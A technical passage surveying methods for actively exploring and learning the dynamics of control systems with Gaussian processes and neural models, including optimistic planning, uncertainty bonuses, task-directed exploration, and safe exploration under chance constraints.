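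Planning ahead made a large difference only on the pendulum. On the two-link arm, the binary sequence tied with replanning, and on the unicycle the two differed by less than the typical variation between runs. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues suggest that binary sequences do well on systems that are close to linear, such as rigid bodies driven by torques, where several state entries respond linearly to the input.

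They also set the input limits so that random signals could not easily drive the system everywhere, but active methods could still drive it far. The results therefore apply to systems of intermediate difficulty. Planning would probably have a smaller advantage on a machine with a stronger motor.

Target-then-steer never beat joint optimisation in this benchmark, but it can when the system has to travel a long way. Tang, Fujimoto and Maruta (2022), in *Actively Learning Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems Through Global and Local Explorations*, simulated a pole on a cart and two robot arms, all with tight limits on the actions, and ran each method 20 times. On the cart, joint optimisation gave the least accurate models. The pole needed many steps to swing up, and with such a long horizon the optimiser usually found a plan that never got the pole to the top, while target-then-steer got it there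 gradually.

The ranking was reversed on the two arms, because target-then-steer used a whole route to reach one informative point. Joint optimisation needed so much memory on the arms that it could run for only four rounds.

Tang and colleagues propose a compromise that had the lowest errors overall and the highest coverage on all three systems:

1. Search the whole state-action space for a short informative trajectory, leaving its starting state free.
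2. Steer the system to that starting state.
3. Run the short trajectory, refit the model and repeat.

The difficult optimisation then covers only a few steps, and the long approach requires solving only the easier steering problem. Errors in the model may cause the system to miss the intended starting state. Tang and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a large miss means the model was inaccurate along the route, so the data from the route will improve it.

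### Planning with inaccurate dynamics

Until the model is accurate, its predictions of where actions lead will be partly wrong. Suppose the state is 4, the input is 1, and the true next state is 4.6, but the model predicts 4.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4. There are three common ways to continue the plan from this prediction.

- *Mean planning* continues from 4.3. It is the simplest, and Buisson-Fenet and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Reichel and Hirche all use it.
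- *Sampled planning* draws possible dynamics from the posterior. One draw might give 4.0 and another 4.6. The planner either treats a single draw as the truth, which is known as Thompson sampling, or averages the score of each plan over several draws.
- *Optimistic planning* continues from whichever plausible value leads to the best score. If plausible means within two standard deviations, that could be anything from 3.5 to 5.1.

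Planning with the model's mean prediction can fail where the data run out. With a GP that learns the change in the state, the predicted state stops changing just outside the region covered by the data, so the planner may reject a route that would have worked. Reichel and Hirche point out that a plan may also pass through informative states that the real system cannot reach.

Sampled planning avoids relying on a single guess, but Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) note in *SOMBRL* that drawing a whole function from the posterior is often intractable. It is easy when the function is a weighted sum of fixed features, because each draw is then a list of weights.

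### Optimistic exploration with OPAX

OPAX is the algorithm that Sukhija and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*. It plans one run of T steps at a time, and starts from an upper bound on the information that a run can give about the dynamics:

information gain ≤ ½ Σₜ Σⱼ log(1 + vⱼ(zₜ)/σ²)

The sums run over the steps t and the state entries j, and vⱼ is the model's variance for entry j before the run. The same sum gave 23.1 nats for ten repeated measurements. It is exact when the measurements are unrelated and too high when they overlap. Since it is never too low, there is nothing left to learn from the reachable states if it falls to zero for every policy.

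The next step is an assumption about calibration. With high probability, the true value of every state entry must lie within β√vⱼ(z) of the model's mean at every state-action pair and after every run. There is then some number ηⱼ between −1 and 1 for each state entry such that the true dynamics are

fⱼ(z) = μⱼ(z) + β√vⱼ(z) ηⱼ

Nobody knows the true η, so OPAX lets the planner choose it, as if it were a further set of actions. Sukhija and colleagues describe these choices as hallucinated, because they exist only in the plan. The algorithm is:

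1. Find the policy and the values of η that together maximise the upper bound, with the planned states following the equation above plus noise.
2. Run the policy on the real system, without η.
3. Refit the model and repeat.

The true dynamics are among the planner's options, so the planned score is at least as high as any policy could achieve in reality. The real run usually scores less. Because η can shift a planned state only in proportion to β√v, a large shortfall requires high variance at the states the system actually visits, and the measurements made there reduce that variance. An optimistic plan therefore either reaches informative states or yields data that reduce the uncertainty behind its optimism.

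The convergence theorem for GPs makes this argument precise. It assumes that

- the true dynamics belong to the family of functions associated with the chosen kernel and have a bounded norm, which roughly means that they are as smooth as the kernel implies;
- the noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step, and has the same variance everywhere;
- the planner finds the true maximum before every run.

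After N runs, consider the highest variance that a policy can be expected to meet during a run. For every policy, this is at most proportional to

β_N T^(3/2) √(γ_N/N)

where γ_N is the most information that any N runs could give under this kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel, γ_N grows only as a power of log N, so the bound goes to zero and the model converges everywhere in the reachable set.

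The bound can't be used to estimate how many runs an experiment needs. Since β_N grows in proportion to √γ_N, the bound for a pendulum with three entries in its state-action pair scales as (log N)⁴/√N, which increases until N is about 3,000 and then falls. The actual variance can't rise as data accumulate if the hyperparameters stay fixed, so the bound doesn't track it at smaller N. The theorem is still useful as evidence that the method works in the limit.

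Whether the convergence condition holds also depends on the kernel. For Matérn kernels, a common family for rougher functions, the state-action pair must have fewer than 2ν entries, where ν is the kernel's smoothness parameter. With the popular choice ν = 5/2, the pair must have fewer than five entries, so the theorem covers the pendulum but not the two-link arm, whose state-action pair has six.

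The guarantee is far weaker if the noise is not Gaussian. For sub-Gaussian noise, a broader class that includes uniform noise, the factor β_N becomes β_N^T. Sukhija and colleagues used β = 2 and runs of 100 steps in their pendulum experiment with GPs, so a factor of 2 would become 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

The proof uses the fact that Gaussian noise around two nearby states produces overlapping distributions of next states, which limits the effect of a small prediction error. Without this overlap, the proof must compare two trajectories from slightly different states, and these can separate exponentially even in a linear system. With a squared-exponential kernel, the variance still converges to zero eventually, but the bound is not useful for an experiment of realistic length.

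The hallucinated controls also make planning harder, since they add one dimension per state entry. For the pendulum, the planner chooses three numbers at each step instead of one, and for the running robot, whose state has 18 entries, it chooses 24 instead of 6. In their 2025 paper, Sukhija and colleagues proved that planning with the mean dynamics, without the extra controls, is optimistic if the planner adds a large enough bonus for uncertainty to the reward. They list exploration without a task among the settings where this simpler method has a guarantee.

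The experiments in the OPAX paper fit this later result. Sukhija and colleagues compared random actions with mean, sampled and optimistic planning on a pendulum, using ten random seeds. They measured the highest remaining uncertainty over reachable state-action pairs. With GPs, all three planners reduced this uncertainty faster than random actions and performed about equally well. With ensembles of neural networks, the optimistic planner ended with slightly lower uncertainty than the other two.

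They then tested whether the models were good enough to control the systems. Across the smaller benchmarks, models learned through active exploration did considerably better than those learned from random actions. On MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the model learned from random actions could not solve the task. Sampled planning did slightly worse there than the other planners. On a simulated robot arm with four blocks and 58 state entries, a simplified version of OPAX matched the best alternatives, though with only three seeds.

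These experiments give little reason to choose optimistic planning over mean planning for a GP on a small system. They also don't match the theorem's assumptions. On the pendulum, the planner planned only 20 steps ahead in a 100-step run, and it searched by sampling up to 500 candidate sequences in each of 10 rounds, which may miss the true maximum.

### When the model already knows the surroundings

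A planner also needs a score that changes when the plan changes. In the earlier example with one measurement at 0, the slope of the variance is 0.85 at a distance of 0.7 length scales, but zero at the measurement and only 0.0007 at three length scales. In the middle of a well-measured region, the variance is close to zero in every direction, so a small change to the actions barely changes the score and a gradient-based optimiser has almost no gradient to follow.

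Reichel and Hirche examined this problem in November 2026 with a simulated mass on a lightly damped spring. The learner knew how the input acted and had to learn the rest of the dynamics, for positions and velocities between −10 and 10. It started at position 1, at rest. They compared three ways of planning:

- maximise the variance along the route, over 20 steps;
- minimise the variance that would remain over the whole domain after the run, over the same 20 steps;
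- minimise the remaining variance over the whole domain, with a horizon that adapts to the model's uncertainty.

The adaptive horizon depends on a bound d(t) on how far the real trajectory may have drifted from the planned one. The bound starts at zero and grows as

d′(t) = L d(t) + β √v(x(t))

where v is summed over the state entries, L describes how quickly nearby trajectories can separate, and β sets the width of the error band. The plan ends when d reaches a chosen limit. Reichel and Hirche set L to 2, β to 0.5 and the limit to 2. If the standard deviation along the route is 10, this gives a plan of 0.29 time units. If it is 0.1, the plan lasts 2.2 units. Plans are therefore short in unknown regions and long in familiar ones.

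They repeated each experiment with 15 combinations of kernel settings. In one version the learner started with no data, and in another it started with 100 noise-free measurements with position and velocity both between −3 and 3. In the last, it started with 120 on a ring around the start, at distances of 4 to 6 from the origin. The table gives the reduction in RMSE under replanning, so higher is better. A model that predicted zero everywhere would have an RMSE of 13.4.

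| Data at the start | Result over the 15 settings | Variance along the route | Whole domain, fixed horizon | Whole domain, adaptive horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Best | 13.31 | 13.17 | 12.47 |
| None | Upper quartile | 13.14 | 13.03 | 11.94 |
| None | Median | 12.66 | 12.71 | 9.41 |
| 100 points near the start | Best | 7.43 | 10.60 | 7.28 |
| 100 points near the start | Upper quartile | 0.07 | 3.01 | 6.16 |
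| 100 points near the start | Median | 0.03 | 0.04 | 4.76 |
| 120 points on a ring | Best | 5.98 | 8.58 | 5.31 |
| 120 points on a ring | Upper quartile | 0.65 | 5.73 | 4.03 |
| 120 points on a ring | Median | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.99 |

With no initial data, planning for variance along the route did about as well as planning with the whole-domain score, and better than planning with the adaptive horizon. There was something to learn nearby in every direction, and the adaptive method's short plans only slowed it down.

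When the learner was given 100 measurements near the starting point, planning for variance hardly improved the model in most settings. The learner probably ended up with a worse model than if it had been given none, because the data flattened the score around the starting point. An engineer who begins with a large dataset from normal operation could have the same problem.

Reichel and Hirche credit both of their changes, the whole-domain score and the adaptive horizon, but the table suggests that the horizon accounted for most of the reduction in the typical case. With the fixed horizon, even the whole-domain score gave a median reduction of only 0.04. That score depends on the covariance between the measured point z and distant points z′, which can't exceed √(v(z)v(z′)). When v(z) is nearly zero, the covariance is too, so the whole-domain score can also become almost flat. A longer plan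 reaches past the flat region. With full force towards the origin, the mass leaves the measured square in about 0.46 time units, well within a plan of 2.2.

With the ring of data, planning for variance never found a route across the measured band, but the adaptive planner soon did. The fixed-horizon version of the whole-domain score gave the largest improvements under favourable kernel settings, and the adaptive version was more reliable under the others. When the plan was made in full and then run without replanning, the adaptive method's median improvement fell from 4.76 to 2.48 with the square of data and from 2.99 to 0.91 with the ring.

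All these results come from one system with linear dynamics and one starting point. The constants L and β should come from error bounds on the GP, but Reichel and Hirche used the same values for all 15 kernels. The drift limit in these experiments was therefore closer to a tuning parameter than a guarantee.

### Getting trapped in one basin

An experiment on a system with several stable states can get stuck in one part of the state space, even if the planner has a good score. Arbelaiz and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with a simulated system that has two stable states, at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Each has a basin, the set of states from which the system settles there if left alone. Without an input, the system can stay in one basin for a long time and repeatedly produce nearly the same data.

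The single input, limited to between −3 and 3, acts only on the second state entry, which in turn drives the first. Its effect is weaker on the left, with a gain of 0.62 at the left resting state and 1.38 at the right one. The published equations show that crossing requires a sustained input more than a strong one. Without noise, a steady input of about 0.53 is enough to push the system out of the left basin eventually. Even at full strength, the first state entry takes about 12 steps to reach the midline from the experiment's starting point, (−1, 0), and about 18 from the left resting state.

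Arbelaiz and colleagues used replanning with sampled dynamics:

1. Draw 10 sets of weights from the model's posterior and 10 sequences of noise, and combine them into 100 scenarios.
2. Draw 200 candidate input sequences and simulate each of them in every scenario.
3. Score each sequence by the average information it would give about the dynamics over the region of interest.
4. Keep the best 25 sequences, draw 200 new ones that resemble them, and repeat until there have been seven rounds.
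5. Apply the first input of the best sequence, update the model and plan again.

This search, the cross-entropy method, does not use gradients, so a locally flat score is less of an obstacle. It still needs some candidates that reach informative states within the horizon. It also requires 140,000 simulated trajectories for every input, and the system is sampled every tenth of a second.

The experiments used horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 15 steps, with 250 samples per run and 20 runs per horizon. Longer horizons generally reduced uncertainty faster, left fewer runs with high uncertainty at the end, and led to more crossings between the basins. With a two-step horizon, the planner can evaluate only measurements close to the current state, so it can reach the other basin only if a series of small local gains happens to lead there.

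Arbelaiz and colleagues compared the planned inputs with a zero input, white noise, pink noise and a sine wave. They scaled the last three to the same average power as the planned inputs, so that the planned inputs could not do better merely by using more power. Planned inputs did much better than white noise. Pink noise was the best of the preset signals, because it sometimes pushes one way for long enough to cross. The errors over the region of interest followed the same pattern as the uncertainty.

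Matching the power makes the comparison with the planner fair, but it also fixes the preset signals at a strength that suited the planner. An engineer could use more power within the same limits, or hold each input for 20 steps. On a system like this one, it would be sensible to test such a signal before building a planner.

### Setting the planning horizon

The horizon has to be long enough for the system to leave the region where the model is already accurate. Tang and colleagues recommend estimating this length by simulating the system with rough physical equations, even inaccurate ones. The experimenter picks several states far from the start and finds by trial and error how many steps the simulated system needs to reach them. If no equations are available, they advise choosing a fairly long horizon for the steering phase. Too short a horizon makes the target unreachable, while one that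 is too long uses extra samples on the way to the target, and these may add little information.

Prediction errors limit how far ahead it is worth planning. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.1 length scales. If the dynamics shrink differences between states by a tenth per step, the earlier bound on accumulated error is 0.8 length scales after 15 steps. If they stretch differences by a tenth per step, the bound is 3.2, and the states predicted late in the plan may be far from those the system reaches. Replanning is less affected by this than plan-then-run, because each new plan starts from the measured state.

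With plan-then-run, the horizon also sets how often the model is updated with new data. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues warn that a long horizon delays these updates and a short one makes the exploration short-sighted. When no single horizon avoids both problems, the experimenter can run only the first part of each plan, for example by planning 30 steps and replanning after 10. This takes a tenth as many optimisations as replanning at every step.

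## Exploring for one task or for the whole system

The planners in the previous section search for informative data anywhere the system can go. An engineer who needs the model for only one task may not need most of that data. To swing a pendulum up, for example, a controller needs accurate predictions only on and near the route from hanging to upright. A route 30 length scales long passes through about a few dozen cells, whether there are 1,000 in total, as counted earlier for the pendulum, or a million, as for a six-entry state-action pair. The share of data that the learner could skip therefore grows quickly with the size of the system. However, the learner does not know the best route in advance, and data from one route may be of little help with a second task.

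### How pursuing reward concentrates the data

A task usually takes the form of a reward r(x, u), a number that rates applying action u in state x. The simplest way to explore for a task is greedy exploration, where each run uses the policy with the highest reward according to the current model. The data then concentrate where the model predicts high rewards.

Greedy exploration corrects a model that overestimates the reward in some region, because the learner goes there and collects new data. If the model underestimates the reward, the learner stays away and the error remains. Even a small penalty on large actions can keep the learner away from rewarding states, because it may settle for small actions that never reach them. In the SOMBRL paper, Sukhija and colleagues added such a penalty to two simulated tasks, one with a pole on a cart and one with a finger that spins an object. A greedy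 learner with a neural network model failed at both.

Whether data from one task help with another depends on the model. Suppose the first task in the earlier example, x′ = 0.9x + u, is to hold the state at 2, so the data gather around x = 2 and u = 0.2. If the second task is to hold the state at 8, these data are useless to a GP with a length scale of 1. A linear model fitted to the same data works for both tasks, provided the inputs varied enough to separate its two coefficients.

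### Dual control

Around 1960, the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that an action on an unknown system both moves the system and produces information that can improve later actions. He called the problem of choosing actions for both effects dual control.

A motor with unknown polarity shows why both effects matter. Let

x′ = x + bu, with u between −1 and 1

where b is either 1 or −1, with equal odds. The state starts at 1, noise is negligible, and the cost is the sum of x² over the next ten steps. An input u leads to 1 + u or 1 − u, so the expected value of x² after one step is 1 + u². A controller that minimises the expected cost of the next step therefore applies no input. It learns nothing, faces the same choice again, and ends with a cost of 10. Applying 0.1 instead raises the expected cost of the first step by only 0.01 and reveals the sign of b. The controller can then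 drive the state to zero, for a total cost of about 1.

An exact solution treats the learner's knowledge as part of the state and accounts for how each action will change that knowledge when planning. In the motor example, this knowledge is a single number, the probability that b is 1. For a GP, it is a distribution over functions. *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Paria and colleagues, 2021) describes the modern form of this approach as ideal but intractable in large state spaces, so practical methods approximate it.

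PILCO gets some exploration from the shape of its cost. The cost saturates, which means that it levels off at 1 far from the target:

cost = 1 − exp(−d²/2)

Here d is the distance from the target, in units of the cost's width. If the model predicts a state at distance 3 with certainty, the cost is 0.99. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 2, the expected cost falls to 0.82, because the state may end up near the target and the cost can hardly rise further. At the target, the same uncertainty raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.55. PILCO therefore favours uncertain outcomes while its policy performs badly and avoids them once the policy performs well. If the cost were the squared distance, uncertainty would always raise the expected cost.

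This exploration is a by-product, because PILCO's objective does not reward runs for improving the model. *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory* (Mehta, Char and colleagues, 2022) therefore classifies PILCO as greedy.

In the motor example, Thompson sampling draws a sign for b, treats it as correct and applies a full input of 1 or −1. Half the time this solves the task at once. Otherwise the state moves to 2 and needs two more steps to return to zero, so the expected cost is 2.5. This is much better than never acting, but worse than the small probe, because Thompson sampling does not test the sign with a small input first.

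H-UCRL, which Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause introduced in 2020, plans optimistically. It uses the same extra controls as OPAX but chooses them to maximise reward instead of information. It sends the system into regions that look bad only because the model is uncertain, but never into regions that would be bad even under the most favourable plausible dynamics. Learning the task therefore takes less data, but the model of the avoided regions stays poor.

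### A bonus for uncertainty

SOMBRL, the 2025 method of Sukhija and colleagues, plans with the model's mean prediction and adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward. Before each run, it looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

Σₜ [r(xₜ, uₜ) + λ√v(xₜ, uₜ)], with xₜ₊₁ = μ(xₜ, uₜ) + wₜ

where v is the model's variance summed over the state entries. With λ = 0, the method is greedy, and as λ grows it approaches pure exploration.

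A large enough bonus makes this planning optimistic, meaning that the objective is at least as high as the reward the policy would actually earn. This holds because the error in the policy's predicted reward is at most proportional to the uncertainty along its route.

The guarantee concerns regret, which is the total reward lost over N runs compared with always using the best policy. Under assumptions much like those of the OPAX theorem, plus a bounded reward, the regret is at most proportional to

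γ_N^(3/2) √N

where γ_N is again the most information that N runs could give. For a squared-exponential kernel, the average loss per run therefore goes to zero. For a pendulum, the bound on this average scales as (log N)⁶/√N, which rises until N is about 160,000, so it is no more use than the OPAX bound for planning the length of an experiment. A low regret also does not require a model that is accurate everywhere, because the best policy may visit only a small part of the state space.

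The theory requires a very large bonus. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, which extends SOMBRL, sets λ to the maximum reward per step times the length of the run times β, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With a maximum reward of 1, runs of 100 steps, β = 2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, λ is 2,000. A model standard deviation of 0.01 would then give a bonus per step of 20 times the maximum reward, and the method would explore almost without regard to the task. Sukhija and colleagues tune λ instead, so their experiments do not test the version that the theorem covers.

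In tests with GP models and five random seeds, SOMBRL did best on a simulated pendulum and on MountainCar. H-UCRL did better than the greedy methods but needed about three times as much computing time as SOMBRL. The remaining experiments used neural networks and included a simulated humanoid with 67 state entries and 21 inputs, too large for the extra controls of H-UCRL to be practical.

Sukhija and colleagues also taught a radio-controlled car to drift into a parking position in 20 runs. The reward was sparse, so most of the car's states earned little or nothing. Without the bonus, the same method succeeded in only one of five attempts, and in the other four the car learned to stay still. In simulation, with a denser reward that guided the car throughout, the two versions did about equally well. The bonus also made little difference on most of the tasks that used camera images.

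### When the system changes over time

If the system wears or drifts, old data can mislead the model. A GP's variance depends on where the measurements were made but not on when. If a pendulum's motor loses half its strength, a GP fitted to all the data will keep predicting the old response with high confidence. The SOMBRL extension shows that the error then has two parts:

error ≤ β√v + ξ × (total change in the dynamics since the oldest run kept)

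The factor ξ grows with the amount of data kept. The extension limits the second part in one of two ways: it either deletes all data every p runs or keeps only the latest p runs. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is then at most proportional to

N√(γ_p³/p) + γ_p p^(3/2) P_N

where P_N is the total change in the dynamics over N runs. Keeping more data reduces the first term and increases the second. If the system wears at a constant rate, P_N is proportional to N, and no choice of p makes the bound on the average loss go to zero. The learner is always somewhat behind.

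In a pendulum test with GP models, the maximum torque began to fall after ten runs and ended at half its original value. SOMBRL, which kept all the data, did not adapt, but both versions that discarded old data recovered. On a real radio-controlled car that gradually lost throttle from run 14, the version with resets could still park after 30 runs, but SOMBRL could not.

The experiments covered only gradual weakening, and the learner did not choose p itself. Discarding data also makes the model lose what it had learned about places the system does not visit during the current task, a loss these single-task tests would not reveal. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer make time an input of the GP, so their approach can keep old data and give it less weight.

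### Information about the best trajectory

The bonus in SOMBRL rewards any uncertainty along the route, including uncertainty that makes no difference to the task. Mehta, Paria and colleagues score a measurement by how much it would reveal about the optimal trajectory, the path the system would follow under the best policy. Their algorithm, BARL, works as follows:

1. Draw several functions from the GP posterior.
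2. Plan the task on each function in simulation, which gives a sample of possible optimal trajectories.
3. Score each candidate measurement by how much its predicted variance would fall if the model already contained the data of one of these trajectories, averaged over the sample.
4. Measure at the best candidate, refit the model and repeat.

For one output, the score is

average over trajectories τ of ½ log((v(z) + σ²) / (v(z | τ) + σ²))

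where v(z | τ) is the variance that would remain at z after adding a noise-free record of τ. This is almost the same as the regional score of Capone and colleagues, with the sampled trajectories in place of a fixed grid of reference points. The region of interest therefore shrinks as the learner finds out where the best policy goes.

Suppose the model has no data and uses the kernel and noise settings from the earlier examples, and the sampled trajectories all follow the same path. A measurement on that path scores 2.31 nats, a measurement one length scale away scores 0.23, and a measurement two length scales away scores 0.01. Ordinary information gain would be 2.31 nats at all three places.

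Mehta and colleagues counted the samples each method needed to control a system as well as the same planner did with the true dynamics. They report that BARL needed 5 to 1,000 times less data than other model-based methods, some of which used neural network models. Compared with greedy exploration using the same GP, BARL needed 1.8 to 3.7 times less data on four of five simulated tasks. On the fifth, controlling the pressure of a fusion plasma, BARL needed 96 samples and greedy exploration needed 36.

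BARL also had the advantage of being able to measure at any state-action pair. *An experimental design perspective on model-based reinforcement learning* (Mehta and Neiswanger, 2022), a plain-language account of the method, compares this to teleporting between states. Such measurement is realistic when the system is a slow simulation, as in fusion research, where simulating 200 milliseconds of plasma can take an hour.

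A follow-up method, TIP, removes this requirement. It plans a sequence of actions from the current state and scores all the resulting measurements together, so it does not count the same information twice. The table gives the median number of samples over five seeds, and a ">" means that the median run had not solved the task after that many samples. All five methods used the same type of GP.

| Task | TIP | Whole dynamics, along a route | Greedy, along a route | BARL, any state | Whole dynamics, any state |
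|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 21 | 36 | 46 | 21 | 56 |
| Pole on a cart | 131 | 161 | 201 | 111 | 121 |
| Plasma pressure | 46 | 276 | 76 | 186 | >1,000 |
| Plasma pressure and rotation | 201 | >500 | >500 | >500 | >1,000 |
| Two-joint arm | 251 | >1,000 | 751 | 251 | >1,500 |

Exploring the whole dynamics beat greedy exploration on the pendulum and cart tasks, but it did much worse on the plasma pressure and arm tasks. The arm's state-action space has 12 dimensions, so 1,000 samples can cover only a tiny part of it. TIP beat both approaches on every task.

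Scoring the measurements together was important. A version of TIP that added up each measurement's separate score needed 36 samples on the pendulum and had not solved the harder plasma task after 500. TIP also needed fewer samples than BARL on both plasma tasks, even though TIP had more limited access. Mehta and colleagues suggest that BARL's search was too crude, since it only picks the best of a set of random candidates.

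The same comparison included H-UCRL and Thompson sampling, neither of which had solved the pendulum after 50,000 samples. However, they used different models and planners from TIP, so the gap cannot be attributed to the exploration rules alone. A drawback of TIP is the computation needed to plan the whole task on every sampled function each time the data change.

These savings reduced accuracy elsewhere. In a single run on the arm, BARL's model was more accurate at the points the controller needed than a model built from the most uncertain points, but much less accurate at random state-action pairs. TIP's models showed the same pattern.

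### Using the model for a second task

In their 2023 experiments with OPAX, Sukhija and colleagues tested how well models transfer between tasks. They trained H-UCRL on particular tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run forwards, and used OPAX and other active exploration methods to collect data without a task. They then used each model to plan for several tasks, with ten seeds. Most of the models were ensembles of neural networks, but one pendulum test used a GP.

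OPAX matched H-UCRL on the tasks H-UCRL had trained for. On three new tasks, H-UCRL did much worse than all the active explorers. These tasks included making the cheetah run backwards and making a simulated swimmer move away from a target it had previously approached. Data from the original tasks would have contained little of the motion that the new ones required.

The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the table above, where exploring the whole dynamics often failed to solve even one task. OPAX's results give the best performance reached over all episodes, whereas Mehta and colleagues counted the samples needed to reach a fixed standard. Whole-system exploration may cover both the first task and later ones when there is enough data, but may cover neither with only a few hundred samples on a large system.

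Before starting a second task, an engineer can check whether a model learned from the first task covers it by planning the new task on the model and looking at the model's predictive variance along the planned trajectory. If the variance is close to the prior variance, the old data do not cover the new task. Low variance suggests that they do, but only if the model is well calibrated.

### Evidence from neural dynamics models

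Three recent studies address the same choice for neural network models rather than GPs. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained learners on 31 simulated tasks, giving some of them only data that another learner had collected while pursuing the task. These learners did worse than the original because their policies led them into states that the data did not cover. Using only the later, more expert half of the data made this worse. Data from pure exploration generally helped, but on hard tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run using camera images, performance was much lower than with task data. Data collected using a mixture of task reward and exploration bonus worked better on these tasks. Letting the learners collect some data with their own policies, about 6 per cent of the dataset on average, restored the lost performance.

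*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of data for a model that predicts a real robot's camera images. One was human demonstrations of successful tasks. The other was robot play, in which the robot followed varied, automatically generated instructions without supervision. With six hours of each, the model trained on play had a lower image error in all six test categories. The difference was small for successful actions (0.082 against 0.084) and larger for events that successful demonstrations rarely contain, such as missed grasps (0.066 against 0.080).

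Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, found that models trained on expert demonstrations may ignore the commanded action. When an expert nearly always does the same thing in a given state, the data do not show what other actions would do, much like the ambiguity under the rule u = −0.5x. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, random actions did not fix this, and the results levelled off or got worse as random data were added. Adding 500 episodes designed to reveal the effects of actions did fix it. With those episodes and about 3,000 demonstrations, the model predicted the robot's own motion as well as one trained on 300,000 demonstrations. The model trained on the larger set still better predicted the motion of the robot and block together on a test in which the robot pushed the block away from its goal. Random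 data worked best in a simple navigation task with four rooms, where episodes could start anywhere. Random actions did much worse when every episode started from the same place, so most of their advantage had come from the varied starting states.

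## Collecting data without breaking safety limits

The planners described so far can send the system to any state where the data are expected to be useful. On a real machine, some of those states cause damage, and scores based on uncertainty make an accident more likely because they favour actions whose outcomes are hard to predict. Suppose a machine breaks when its state exceeds 5, and the noise variance is 0.01. The model predicts that a bold action will take the state to 4.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that a cautious one will take it to 3.6, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The bold action would provide 1.42 nats of information, compared with 0.11 for the cautious one, but it has a 4.5 per cent chance of breaking the machine.

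### Chance constraints, safe sets and backup controllers

A safety constraint is a condition that the state or the action must satisfy at every step, such as a maximum pressure or torque. An engineer can enforce a limit on the action directly, but keeping the state within a limit depends on uncertain predictions. The usual requirement is therefore a chance constraint, under which the condition must hold with at least a stated probability. For a Gaussian prediction, staying below a limit with probability at least 0.977 means keeping the predicted mean at least two standard deviations below the limit.

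If each of 100 independent steps is predicted to be exactly two standard deviations below the limit, the probability that they all stay within it is 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the steps' failure probabilities, whether or not the steps are independent. For 95 per cent safety over 100 steps, each step may fail with probability at most 0.0005, which requires a margin of about 3.3 standard deviations. With a limit of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, this larger margin lowers the highest allowed prediction from 4.2 to 3.7. The same safety over 10,000 steps requires a margin of about 4.4 standard deviations.

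The union bound requires the experimenter to know the number of steps in advance. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a confidence set that contains the true dynamics at all times with probability 1 − δ. If the noise is bounded and every plan satisfies the safety limits for all the dynamics in the set, the whole run is safe with at least that probability, however long it lasts. The band around the predictions is wider, however, because it has to hold everywhere and at all times together.

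Keeping the limits for the next few steps is not enough either. Consider the unstable system

x′ = 1.2x + u, with u between −1 and 1

and suppose that the state must stay between −8 and 8. At x = 5.5 the system is well within its limits, but even the strongest push back leads to 5.6, then to 5.72, and eventually past 8.

A safe set is a set of states, all within the limits, in which a known controller, called the backup controller, can keep the system indefinitely. In the example, the backup controller can apply u = −1.2x, cut off at −1 and 1. With a perfect model, the safe set runs from −5 to 5. If the next state can differ from the prediction by up to e, including noise, the safe set shrinks to the range from −5(1 − e) to 5(1 − e).

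| Largest prediction error e | Safe set |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| 0.2 | −4 to 4 |
| 0.1 | −4.5 to 4.5 |
| 0.02 | −4.9 to 4.9 |

If e is above 0.83, there is no safe set and exploration can't begin. Below that, better predictions enlarge the safe set, which lets the learner collect data in new states and improve the predictions there. No amount of data will extend the set beyond 5, because the motor is too weak.

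### Choosing safe input ramps

The problem is simplest when a system's output depends only on its last few inputs, as in the earlier fuel injection model. Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, a corrected version of a paper from 2018, treat this case. They use one GP for the output and another for a safety value, which the experimenter must be able to measure and which is negative when the system is unsafe. The input moves in ramps, each a straight line from the current input to a new end point:

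1. Run some initial ramps in a small region that an expert considers safe.
2. For each candidate ramp, divided into five points, estimate the probability that all five safety values are at least zero.
3. Among the ramps for which this probability exceeds 1 − α, choose the one whose five outputs are jointly the most uncertain, as measured by the determinant of their covariance matrix.
4. Run it, refit both GPs and repeat.

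If the safety GP's uncertainty estimates are correct, setting α = δ/N makes all N ramps safe with probability at least 1 − δ. For 250 ramps and δ = 0.05, α is 0.0002. However, Zimmer and colleagues ran 250 ramps with α at 0.5 or more in their test on a high-pressure fuel injection system. The planner could therefore choose ramps with a 50% chance of exceeding the pressure limit of 18 MPa, and the theorem gave no useful guarantee. Such a system limits the damage by interrupting a ramp when the pressure passes the limit.

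Zimmer and colleagues also compared their method with random ramps. The random method drew end points until one passed the safety test, then ran the ramp to that point. On a simulated system with two inputs, the planned ramps lowered the RMSE and covered the safe region faster, and gave more consistent results over five repetitions. Both methods had to pass the same safety test, so the improvement came from the choice of ramps. Their algorithm ran fast enough on a desktop computer for real-time use.

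### Plans that end in a safe set

For a robot, the planner also has to predict the states that its actions will lead to, and the uncertainty in these predictions accumulates. Koller, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and Krause addressed this in 2018 with SafeMPC, a form of model predictive control, which replans at every step. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, build on this scheme, which works as follows:

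1. Start with a set that contains only the current state.
2. For each planned step, compute a set that contains every next state the GP's confidence band allows.
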